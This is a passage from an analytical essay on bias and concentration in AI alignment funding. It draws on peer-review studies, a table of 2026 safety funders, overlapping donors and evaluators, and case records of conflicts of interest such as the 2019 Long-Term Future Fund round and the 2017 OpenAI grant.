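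Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Those who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. Scores rose by about one point (0.86 to 1.10, depending on the controls) from the closest pairs of evaluator and proposal to the farthest. This is a large effect, since the standard deviation of scores was 1.7 after the researchers removed the average differences between proposals and between evaluators. If the fund had used only the closest expert for each proposal, the average proposal would have moved by about 32 places in the ranking of 150.

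Boudreau and colleagues think evaluators were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise because experts notice more flaws. They doubt that evaluators were marking down competitors out of self-interest, because the harshness rose steadily with closeness instead of jumping for direct rivals, and it did not depend on the evaluator's seniority. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, mention a similar possibility, that reviewers with different levels of expertise pick up different information from the same application.

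Closeness made reviewers kinder at PLOS ONE and harsher at the medical school, but the two studies measured different kinds of closeness. The medical evaluators could not see names, and their closeness to a proposal depended on its subject. Two people can study the same disease and belong to opposing schools of thought. Perhaps knowing a subject makes reviewers notice flaws, while sharing a school of thought or a friendship makes them forgive flaws. That would fit both results, although neither study tested it directly.

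The experiment also bears on the worked example's assumption that a judge gets a noisier reading of an outsider. Under that assumption, scores for distant proposals should have been more scattered if evaluators reported their raw impressions, and less scattered if they discounted those impressions sensibly, as the imaginary judge did. Boudreau and colleagues found no difference in scatter. They did find signs that the closest experts were more discerning, particularly among the best proposals. The evidence therefore supports the idea that insiders understand familiar work better, but not the specific way the worked example modeled it.

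Novel proposals also did worse. Boudreau and colleagues called a proposal novel if it combined keywords that no earlier paper had combined. Going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points in their main estimate. The penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth, and modest novelty helped. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, and this estimate comes from the 689 ratings of proposals by the university's own researchers. Without any controls for the proposal and its author, the penalty was only 0.25 points and not clearly different from zero. They also could not rule out that very novel projects really are worse on average. If the penalty is real, it weakens the case for funders to trust insiders to recognise promising ideas of low status.

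### What carries over to alignment funding

The Swedish fellowships resemble alignment grants most closely. Reviewers there had to predict what individual early-career researchers would do with the money, and ties between applicants and reviewers were common enough that the council kept a record of them. Alignment funding still differs from all of these settings in several ways, and the differences would not all affect bias in the same way.

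Evaluators and applicants are less separate in alignment, which would probably enlarge the bias. About one in eight of the Swedish applicants had a tie to a committee member. The share is likely to be higher when evaluators are working researchers who hear about projects from friends and colleagues. Excluding the tied evaluator would also help less, since the remaining evaluators may be friends with both the applicant and the excluded evaluator. If nearly every insider has a tie to some evaluator, ties will no longer favor some insiders over others and will disadvantage only outsiders.

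Each judge's preferences matter more on a small panel. If a judge scores a friend half a point too high, the average on a panel of five rises by only 0.1 points, but the friend gets the full half point if the judge decides alone, as grantmakers in Manifund's programme can. Scores from small panels also depend more on luck. If alignment evaluators agreed with each other only as much as PLOS ONE reviewers did, the average of five independent scores would have a reliability of about 0.54, and the average of two about 0.32. These figures come from the Spearman–Brown formula, the standard way to estimate how reliability grows as more ratings are averaged. Anyone can get an unluckily low score, but an insider may have more chances to try again with somebody who knows her.

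Scarce funding magnifies the effect of a bias in scores, just as it widened the gap between insiders and outsiders in the worked example. At PLOS ONE, reviewers scored their co-authors' papers about 0.27 standard deviations higher than the most distant reviewers did. Suppose every judge gives an applicant this bonus and scores follow a bell curve. If the fund accepts 70% of applicants, roughly PLOS ONE's rate, the bonus raises the applicant's chances from 70% to 79%. If it accepts 10%, the bonus raises them from 10% to 16%, an increase of more than half.

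Alignment research has no agreed measure of success. This should also enlarge the bias, because vague criteria give judges more room to prefer work like their own, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. PLOS ONE had an unusually narrow criterion, yet its reviewers disagreed as much as reviewers elsewhere and still favoured authors close to them. A clearer definition of good alignment research might therefore change little if evaluators disagree about which methods produce it.

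Grants to individuals could increase both the bias and the benefit of personal knowledge. A reviewer at PLOS ONE had a finished manuscript, while an evaluator of a new alignment researcher may have only a few forum posts and a friend's recommendation. These studies do not show whether the friend's knowledge or affection would influence the decision more.

Expert scrutiny might reduce the bias. If alignment evaluators resemble the medical faculty, they will be hardest on proposals close to their own research, because they know best what could go wrong. But the medical faculty could not see the authors' names. Alignment evaluators usually can, and it is unknown whether they would be as strict with a friend's proposal. Less competition for money might also help. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an experiment by Balietti and colleagues in which people judging creative work gave more self-serving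 reviews as competition increased. Many alignment evaluators do the same kind of work as the applicants, so they may have more reason to protect their own projects when funding is scarce.

The most important unknown is how much alignment insiders know. In Li's data, insiders' knowledge slightly outweighed their bias, which she could establish because other scientists cite the results of medical research within a few years. If Yudkowsky is right that the field cannot recognise progress, alignment insiders may have all the bias of the NIH reviewers and little of the knowledge that made up for it. But if quick experiments on today's models are a good guide to what will work later, insiders may have a larger advantage than the NIH reviewers did, because so much of what they know has not been published in journals.

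## How few funders and judges decide who works on alignment?

Whether alignment insiders are mostly well informed or mostly biased, a judge's mistake does less harm if the applicant can take her idea to someone who thinks differently. How many alternatives she has depends on whether one counts the money, the donors behind it, or the people who read applications.

### Where the money comes from

The table is based on Manifund's November 2026 bulletin. It covers all of AI safety, including policy, security and training as well as alignment research. The totals are sums of the rounded figures.

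| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | No |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to major donors) | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation (pools money from over a dozen donors) | no figure | $100M | No |
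| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (fast grants from several donors) | $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences (foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | $10M | $20M | No |
| BlueDot Impact (training organisation) | $0 | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (money from the German investor Jan Beckers) | no figure | $10M | Yes |
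| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund (for 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Yes |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving gave about 72% of the money in 2025 and will give about 54% in 2026. Its giving more than doubles, but its share falls because most other large funders increase their giving faster and the OpenAI Foundation starts giving in 2026.

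Coefficient's 2025 figure is the sum of two lists in its public grants database, $324.3 million from its AI fund and $85.0 million from a fund for wider catastrophic risks. Without the second list, Coefficient's share is about 67%. Manifund found that the database omits the $160 million grant to Resolution, announced in July 2026, and a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Coefficient said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, which would make its share 69%.

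The 2026 figures are less certain. Coefficient is allocating its $1 billion to all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Manifund started its estimate for the OpenAI Foundation from a June statement that more than $130 million in grants were nearly final, but the foundation had not published a list of them by November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 figure is the easiest to confirm, because the fund expected to distribute $34.92 million in that year's round.

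Some money appears in two rows because Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund thinks the overlap doesn't change the overall picture much. The table also leaves out governments and the AI companies, which employ many alignment researchers and choose them through ordinary hiring. The shares therefore describe the money available to people who work outside the companies and without a government grant.

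A funder's share of the money is a poor guide to its influence over who enters the field, since one grant to a large organisation can cost as much as a thousand grants to beginners. BlueDot accounts for less than 1% of the funding expected in 2026, but by 1 November it had made about 1,250 grants that year for work on AI safety and biosecurity. Manifund counts fewer than 400 from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund combined. Most of BlueDot's grants are tiny, but since May 2026 it has also made 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to people changing careers. Coefficient had its own programme for career changers until September 2026, when it gave BlueDot the programme and money to run it. People who want to leave their jobs for alignment research can therefore now apply to one programme instead of two.

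### Who can ask for it

Six of the thirteen funders take general applications. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, just under 8% of the total. The others find most of their grantees through their own research and contacts, or through calls for particular kinds of work. Macroscopic accepts proposals by email but doesn't answer most of them, and Astralis doesn't take unsolicited requests.

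The 8% understates how open the field is. Coefficient has standing calls for training programmes and events, and in September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to propose new AI safety organisations and can give them from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a collaboration with Macroscopic, offered around $10 million for work on what countries other than the US and China can do. But these calls reflect the funder's idea of what the field needs. An unknown researcher whose idea fits none of them must compete for the 8% or hope that somebody notices her.

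### The same donors and some of the same judges

Several funds spend the same people's money. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna supplies most of Coefficient's money, also provided $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn provided the remaining $34.10 million. Both also joined the platform Lightcone Commons. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), the founder's announcement of the platform, lists $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that other funders match it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons account for about 60% of the money expected in 2026, and all three depend heavily on Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna.

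These donors may also gain and lose wealth at the same time. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, calls Tallinn one of the largest shareholders of Anthropic. Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI financially, and asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost most of their value. An applicant who counts on a second fund as a backup could find that both have run out of money.

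Counting donors alone doesn't show how many sets of judges there are, because one donor can pay for several. In 2023 Tallinn was the largest funder of concurrent grant rounds at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, and the two rounds used different evaluators.

The lists of evaluators overlap less than the lists of donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of that year's twelve evaluators, and the 2025 announcement names nine of twelve. Zvi Mowshowitz, Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson are on both lists. Lightcone Commons has fifteen evaluators, of whom Mowshowitz, Scott Alexander and Nate Soares had served on at least one of those panels. Across the three panels, 24 people fill the 30 named seats. The nine anonymous evaluators may include more repeats. Mowshowitz and Alexander returned to the Survival and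 Flourishing Fund in 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* and to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*.

The funds are more closely connected than these lists show, because a few people hold roles at more than one funder. Caleb Parikh led the Long-Term Future Fund and manages the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a spinoff that put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. He also advises the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates for Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and also evaluates for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the board that advises Schmidt Sciences on AI safety.

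Oliver Habryka has more influence over the choice of judges than anyone else on the platform, and his idea of a good judge shapes most of the panel. Any funder may bring an evaluator, and Habryka selects all the others. He also evaluates applications, and his organisation runs both Lightcone Commons and LessWrong. He says he wants people with very different worldviews who will criticise each other's plans, and no evaluator or funder can block another funder's grant.

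Coefficient, the largest funder, has few judges for its size. In November 2025 its technical AI safety team had three grant investigators for more than $140 million of grants that year, or about $47 million each. Those grants were about a quarter of all the money in the 2025 column. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve part-time evaluators recommended less than $3 million each, though they had less time. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) writes that he worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so heavy reliance on heuristics was inevitable. Evaluators who are short of time may well rely on the same heuristics as one another, such as an applicant's reputation among people they all know.

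### The effective number of judges

Twenty judges who all make the same mistake are no better than one. Suppose that n judges each estimate an applicant's quality, that their errors are equally large, and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

judges whose errors are unrelated. This is the effective number of judges. Averaging cancels the part of each error that belongs to one judge alone, but it cannot cancel the part they share.

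Each judge counts in full when r is 0, and all of them together count as one when r is 1. For thirteen funds with r = 0.5, the formula gives 13/7, or about 1.86 independent judges. Ten more funds of the same kind would raise this only to 1.92, and adding more could never bring it to 2, because the ceiling is 1/r. One new judge whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise it to 2.86, if her opinion were properly weighted.

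The formula also weights every fund equally, which overstates the number of independent funds. If each fund is weighted by its expected 2026 budget, thirteen funds with uncorrelated errors are equivalent to only about three equal, independent ones, or about 1.5 if their errors correlate at r = 0.5.

Nobody has measured r among alignment evaluators, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Research on peer review suggests a lower value. Reviewers' scores at PLOS ONE had a reliability of 0.19, roughly the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper. Some of that agreement must have come from real differences in quality, so the correlation between their errors was probably lower still. Thirteen judges with r = 0.19 would count as about four independent judges.

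The Survival and Flourishing Fund's results also suggest disagreement among evaluators. Its 2025 round divided them into a main group and two smaller groups, one concerned with freedom and the other with fairness. The freedom group recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, a research organisation, while the main group recommended $12,000. The main group recommended $289,000 for MATS, which trains alignment researchers, while the freedom group recommended nothing. These sums depend on each group's budget and aims as well as its opinion of the applicant, so they can't be used to estimate r.

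On the other hand, alignment evaluators talk to each other more than journal reviewers do. Those at the Survival and Flourishing Fund adjust their valuations as they discuss the applications. At Lightcone Commons, staff give each application several ratings of one to five stars before the evaluators read it, and evaluators can see each other's project rankings by default. If one evaluator knows something the rest have missed, sharing it will make all of them more accurate. But a mistaken first impression can spread in the same way, which raises r.

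### What concentration adds to bias

In the earlier worked example, a judge who finds outsiders hard to read funds only 7% of the outsiders whose true quality is 2. If an outsider this good can apply to five such judges with unrelated errors, she has about a 29% chance that at least one will fund her. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, her chance is about 21%. If all five make the same error, it is still 7%. An applicant needs only one yes, so moderate correlation between judges' errors hurts her less than it hurts a donor who wants an accurate average of their judgments. Having nobody else to ask hurts her most, because the first refusal is then final.

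Two well-known organisations could still get money after the largest funder turned them away. By January 2025 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had stopped funding several kinds of work, including organisations tied to the rationalist community such as LessWrong and MIRI. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,311,000 of Tallinn's money for the organisation that runs LessWrong and $1,607,000 for MIRI. Soares, MIRI's president, was an evaluator in that round, but his group accounted for only $46,000 of MIRI's sum. A second donor with different views can evidently make up for the first one's withdrawal. This also counts against the idea that the big donors all favour the field's founders. But both organisations were famous within the community, and an unknown applicant has less reason to expect another donor to step in.

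When few donors matter, applicants also know whom they have to please. Shapira, an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, told potential applicants that what gets funded "all comes down to Jaan's philanthropic priorities". The page where Habryka answers applicants' questions does not describe what Lightcone Commons will fund, since each funder decides for itself. It refers them instead to Tallinn's published priorities and to Moskovitz's latest essay about his giving. This guidance spares people from writing hopeless applications, but it also gives a researcher with an unusual idea a reason to rewrite it as something these donors already want. If many researchers do so, the applications will make the donors' taste look like the consensus of the field. No study has measured how often this happens.

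### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

The Long-Term Future Fund was one of the places where an unknown person could ask for a small grant without an introduction. Through 2024 it made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million in total. In 2025 it made 20, worth $1.2 million, and in August 2026 its managers closed it. They did so partly because it was cumbersome to fund individuals, companies and policy projects from within a larger institution, and partly because they thought their other work was more valuable.

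The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund takes applications at any time, typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, and has a full-time head. As of 1 November, its grants had not yet appeared in the public database, so outsiders could not compare its choices with its predecessor's.

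The closure brings in a new decision-maker, Lundin, who has his own fund. Lightcone Commons has also imported live applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, a smaller platform under Manifund. This saves applicants work and may let more evaluators see each proposal, but applications that once went to separate funds can now end up before a single panel.

### Do new donors bring new judges?

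Much more money may become available. Chen noted in late November 2026 that Anthropic had gone public since mid-October. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation, those pledges were worth about $37.8 billion, roughly twenty times the total expected from all thirteen funders in 2026. The pledges are not legally binding, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to alignment research.

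Some newer funders have their own judges. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the OpenAI Foundation's work on making society resilient to AI. The foundation hires its own staff for this, but it has publicly named only two of them besides Zaremba and gives applicants no way to apply. Its staff also answer to a nonprofit whose wealth depends on one AI company. Astralis accepts no money from the major AI companies or their employees and concentrates on Asia and Europe. The GTR fund, based in Berlin, accepts proposals of one to three pages from anyone and aims to reply within 21 days.

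New money can also add an evaluator who shares the existing evaluators' views. The grantmaker who wrote *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* joined Lightcone Commons through a private donor. The post faults academics who never weighed the arguments for misaligned superintelligence, or who disagreed with them, for "not addressing what I see as the core bottlenecks to survival". The grantmaker may be right about the bottlenecks, but an academic whom the existing evaluators rejected for that reason would gain nothing from the additional one.

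In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited nine organisations to give outside opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals, with no power to decide on them. It has named four of the nine, and three of those had been recommended for funding in its own 2025 round.

*Who we'd like as regrantors* names 34 people Manifund would give $50,000 each to grant as they saw fit. Manifund says the list overlaps little with the evaluators at Lightcone Commons, and only Habryka and Richard Ngo are on both. Eight of the 34 are listed as former Manifund grantmakers, and six work at Anthropic. Others are founders who got early money from Manifund, which thinks this is a good way for its network to grow. Each choice has sensible reasons behind it. Former grantmakers have a record, people at the AI companies know things that outsiders don't, and founders may recognise other founders. Manifund also wants people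 who would connect it to other fields, countries and age groups, and admits the list could use more of them. It lists one person in that category, a college student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety research centre.

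## What do alignment funders' own records show?

Funders' records, and the disputes over them, are better evidence of mistakes than the small number of judges, which only makes a mistake harder to escape. Some document a tie, meaning the judge knew the applicant. Others document an apparent conflict of interest, in which the judge stood to gain from the grant or was close to someone who did. It is much harder to document a worse decision, in which the fund passed over a better applicant, and none of the cases below proves one.

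### The April 2019 round

The most informative record is the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a report on a single grant round that explains each grant in the words of the manager keenest on it. The managers received about 100 applications and recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, and the fund eventually paid $875,150 to 21 grantees. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation now runs Lightcone Commons, wrote up 14 of the grants. He tried to give his actual reasons even where he could have offered more defensible ones, and then answered questions in a forum discussion of more than 180 comments.

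One reader asked why the fund had turned other projects down. Habryka replied that some plans had seemed good, but he had lacked the time to assess the people behind them. He thought this probably explained "a skew towards people the granting team had some past interactions with". This is the strongest evidence in the records, because a judge acknowledges that some applicants lost out because they were unknown. The cause looks more like the information gap in the worked example than a dislike of strangers.

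Habryka denied that applicants had to know a manager in person. He had never dealt directly with the recipients of about 6 of his 14 grants. He wrote that he looked for a recommendation from someone he trusted, or good judgment shown in public forum discussions. The recommendation could come from outside the community. A referral from the economist Tyler Cowen, with whom Habryka had exchanged emails once, counted in one applicant's favour. But he also wrote that somebody on the team had a second-hand connection of this kind for the large majority of applications. If he meant all applications, not only the successful ones, most outsiders were already missing from the pool before the judging began.

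Habryka estimated that vetting each applicant the managers didn't know would take at least five more hours of interviews and references, and often ten, for a total of 250 to 500 hours for the round. Without that work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. A reader replied that it was reasonable for two people to work full-time for a month to give away nearly a million dollars well. At $85 an hour, a rate that another reader derived from Habryka's own estimate of staff costs, 500 hours would have cost $42,500, or less than 5% of the money. That seems cheap if even a few of the unvetted plans were good. Habryka answered that the people with the right judgment already had other full-time jobs, so the fund could not simply pay them to work the extra hours.

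Some ties were much closer than a forum acquaintance. Another manager recommended three independent researchers in nearly identical words, saying he learned a lot about AI safety every time he talked with them. He disclosed that he had co-founded a software company with one of the three. MIRI researchers were to assess the work of all three.

Habryka recommended the largest grant of the round, $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. CFAR was giving LessWrong operational support under an arrangement that technically made him its employee, which he disclosed in an edit to his explanation. He wrote that LessWrong did its own hiring and fundraising and that he felt no pressure to avoid criticising CFAR, although working one floor away made him slightly more reluctant to speak harshly of individuals. He did criticise it, writing that some of its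 best staff had left and that it was struggling to attract talent. Both this grant and the one to the former business partner involve apparent conflicts of interest. Showing that either was a worse decision would require comparing it with the applications the fund rejected, most of which are not public.

Readers objected most to two smaller grants. One was $20,000 for a former CFAR instructor who was recovering from burnout and wanted to try new projects. Habryka didn't know her well enough to judge her work and relied on people he trusted. A reader complained that organisations had a history of applying a lower standard to members of the Bay Area community. Habryka argued that people who burn out in valuable jobs should have time to recover, and said he was unlikely to renew the grant unless she found an exciting new direction. This grant comes closest of any in the round to rewarding membership,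 since her past service to the community was part of the case for it. But that service was also evidence about her, and the people who vouched for her may have known her work well.

The other grant was $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky, to about 650 contestants at mathematics olympiads. Habryka did not know the applicant and had no strong endorsement of him, which he called the weakest link in the argument. A critic wrote that the grant lacked evidence and that several books about effective altruism would be cheaper and more relevant. Habryka answered that he thought his reasons were strong enough, though "not necessarily to convince a completely independent observer". He expected them to persuade someone who already knew the community and its work. If this grant shows a bias, it is towards the community's ideas rather than towards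 friends.

In other decisions in the round, Habryka went against his own opinions. He thought a doctoral student's research on limiting the side effects of AI systems was very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment, but he recommended funding it because other researchers he trusted were enthusiastic and because he admired how the student worked. This is evidence that he didn't simply favor his own school of thought, although the deciding opinions still came from people he already trusted.

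The forum discussion also gives a rare view of unsuccessful applications, because Habryka offered public feedback to anyone who asked. One applicant that asked was the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Habryka said he doubted the importance of its subject, had had bad experiences with some of its team, and expected it to struggle to recruit at its base in Alaska. Its director replied that the organisation had staff in London and Oxford and partners at several universities. Knowing the judges is not always an advantage, since Habryka's experience with the team evidently counted against this applicant.

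When the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group that works partly on policy, applied to the fund, Habryka was pleasantly surprised by its papers, but neither he nor the other managers had read any of them before. He inferred that people like them were probably not its audience, and said he was not very excited about outreach to policymakers. The institute replied that the managers were part of its audience, that people without experience of policy outreach tend to be less comfortable with it, and that proposals should be judged by reviewers who know the subject. Habryka explained that he was one of five voting members, was not the fund's policy expert and had recommended the grant. The episode shows how a judge can treat his own reading habits as evidence of an applicant's worth, though it doesn't show that Habryka's unfamiliarity with the papers sank the application.

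One reader who defended the fund calculated that 20 of the 23 recommended grants, with 73% of the money, went to people whom neither individual donors nor larger funders would have found. The figure fell to 16 grants when he left out four that several commenters had questioned. He relied on his own sense of what other donors would do, and the fact that others would have missed a grant doesn't show that it was a good one. Still, a fund that finds people whom nobody else would support is doing part of what critics of insularity ask for.

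### The OpenAI grant

A much larger case dates from March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed in response a partnership in which its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

The announcement disclosed that two researchers at the recipient, OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy: Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. It also disclosed that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties look like a clear conflict of interest. A forum commenter later pointed out that nothing in the published account of the process suggests that any of the three stayed out of the decision.

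Whether the grant was a mistake is a separate question. Open Philanthropy was paying partly for a seat on the board, and the value of that seat depends on how OpenAI would have behaved without it. The advisers' closeness to OpenAI also gave Open Philanthropy information that few other funders could have had. Open Philanthropy had acknowledged in 2016 that it sometimes could not separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it, and that this greatly raised the risk of not being objective.

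Outsiders would probably not learn of such ties today. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, decision-makers consider relationships before approving any grant, but since August 2017 the organisation has generally not published them. It also removed most of the old disclosures from its website, leaving a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the basic case for a grant. It said that some disclosures intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of its staff and grantees. That is a legitimate concern, especially when the tie is romantic. But the policy means that outsiders can't infer how many ties exist from the few that are published, and that critics of the field's largest funder have to rely on gossip, social media and journalism.

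### A census of grantmakers' careers

Judges may also favour people whose careers resemble their own, even if they don't know them. In 2025 the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund, published a series of forum posts accusing AI safety funders of this. He had earlier estimated that the field employed three researchers for every advocate working on US AI policy, and thought the ratio should be reversed. He attributed the imbalance to the grantmakers being mostly researchers themselves.

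To test it, he went through the public biographies of grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found one person with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one, for a total equivalent to five advocates. Using the same method, he counted 19 researchers, or almost four for every advocate.

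The weights are arbitrary, but researchers outnumber advocates whatever weights are used. There are 2.2 researchers per advocate if all five close calls count only as advocates, and 8.6 if they all count as researchers. More serious problems are that he did the classifying alone, had been denied a grant by one of these funders, and counted recent graduates as researchers. He also had to leave out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous evaluators.

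Even an accurate census would not show why the funders prefer research. They may prefer it because their staff are researchers, or they may have hired researchers because they had already concluded that research mattered more. The author says that he ruled out the objective reasons for this preference earlier in the series, but a funder who disagrees with that argument has no reason to accept his diagnosis of bias. He sent a draft to all five funders a week before publication. Several corrected factual errors, but none gave an answer on the main point that satisfied him. Open Philanthropy had hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its decision about his organisation, and Longview was advertising for an AI policy expert by June. This suggests that at least two funders saw some need for the expertise he said was missing.

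His posts concern policy work more than alignment research, but the mechanism would apply to both. It also fits Habryka's coolness towards policy outreach in 2019. The census documents a resemblance between judges and grantees, which is weaker evidence of bias than a personal tie would be, and much weaker than a bad decision would be.

### Friends, partners and housemates

Celia Ford's December 2025 article in Transformer is the widest survey of personal ties. Ford was writing about Coefficient Giving, the outlet's main funder. She reported that it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company.

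Her most detailed example is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation tied to effective altruism. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Christiano, was one of Karnofsky's housemates in the 2017 disclosure and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

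Ford writes that such ties create at least the appearance of conflicts of interest. She also notes that academics marry each other so often that universities have a name for the problem of finding two jobs in one place. She doesn't identify a grant that went to the wrong applicant. Alex Altair says he finds it much easier to vet people he already knows, which explains how a preference for them could arise, but he was describing recruitment for one small research team.

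Ford comes closest to showing harm to research quality in reporting a complaint from academics who study language processing. They say newcomers to mechanistic interpretability give too little attention to mainstream academic venues and so rediscover existing methods. If this is common, funders have been paying for some work twice, and an outside judge might have noticed. Ford doesn't say how often this happens, and the academics have their own work to defend.

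Some readers thought the article was out of date. One commenter at Transformer argued that training programmes had recruited mainly among rationalists and effective altruists before ChatGPT, when most interested people were in those communities, but now look elsewhere. BlueDot Impact, for instance, advertises on LinkedIn. Another pointed out that most participants in the MATS training programme publish at a main academic conference, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had run a £15 million grant programme but could fund only half the projects it wanted to support. A third, who runs an AI safety programme, agreed with Ford and thought the community overemphasised fast progress within its existing paradigm.

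The objections are persuasive about who now tries to enter the field. Ford herself reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. The objections are much less informative about who decides on grants, since a fund can attract thousands of strangers and still have the same few people read their applications. Neither side offers figures on how strangers fare once they apply.

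The weakest case is a forum thread that alleged romantic ties between Open Philanthropy grantmakers and the leaders of several Bay Area alignment organisations. The poster concluded that close connections with the funder's staff seemed almost necessary to get money. Replies disputed parts of the evidence. One noted that the Alignment Research Center had publicly received only $265,000, and that no public record showed a grant from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, though a private one was possible.

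Another reply explained the ties differently. People who care about AI safety move to Berkeley because the others are there. They share offices and go to the same parties, and those who have been around longest often run organisations or make grants. Unless they deliberately look elsewhere, some will date each other. On this account, experience in the field leads to both the money and the relationship, so the relationship need not have caused the grant. Favouritism is still possible, because a grantmaker may judge an applicant more favourably after getting to know them through years of work in the field. If the allegations are accurate, they establish ties and apparent conflicts of interest, but not whether the grant decisions were good.

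### How the grantees turned out

Grantees' results could in principle show whether these close ties led to worse grants. The best-known attempt to collect such results is Sempere's (2021) *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which used public information to look up what the fund's grantees had done with their money. Sempere chose this group because they had passed a fairly high bar and were easy to list. He consulted few other people because doing so would have taken much more work, and because he wanted to see how much a reviewer could learn without it.

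The method favours grantees whose work leaves a public record, so a prolific blogger could look more successful than someone who spent the year advising an organisation in private. Sempere also took up the review at the suggestion of Ozzie Gooen, and the fund had recommended $70,000 for Gooen's forecasting software in April 2019. There is no sign that this connection affected the review, but it shows how easily the field's critics, judges and grantees can know each other.

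More basically, the review covers only people who got money, so it could not show whether rejected applicants would have done better. A high overall success rate also would not show how marginal insiders compared with marginal outsiders.

The fund's plans for follow-up had a similar gap. Habryka wrote in 2019 that thorough follow-ups would take more time than the managers had, so he would examine past grants when grantees reapplied, as he expected many to do. But grantees who fail and leave the field, or succeed and find a salaried job, don't reapply. Reviewing only those who return could make the fund's record look better or worse than it was.

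One applicant Habryka had decided not to recommend did report back. He had asked for five months of funding to study whether a project to rebuild civilisation after a collapse would be feasible. Habryka thought well of him but was not convinced that the subject deserved scarce money. The applicant spent a couple of months on the question anyway, concluded that such a project would need the resources of a state, and moved on to other risks. His report somewhat supports Habryka's caution, although the applicant still thought the project worthwhile for people with the right skills. Funds would need dozens of such reports to learn anything general about the people they turn away.

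Reviewers would also need to know which research had succeeded, but alignment has few outside checks on this. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. One person did all the coding, and new papers come out before anyone has had time to replicate them, so the zero probably overstates the problem. But if independent checks are as rare as the pilot suggests, reviewers will often have to ask other insiders whether a grantee's results hold up.

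### How many cases it would take

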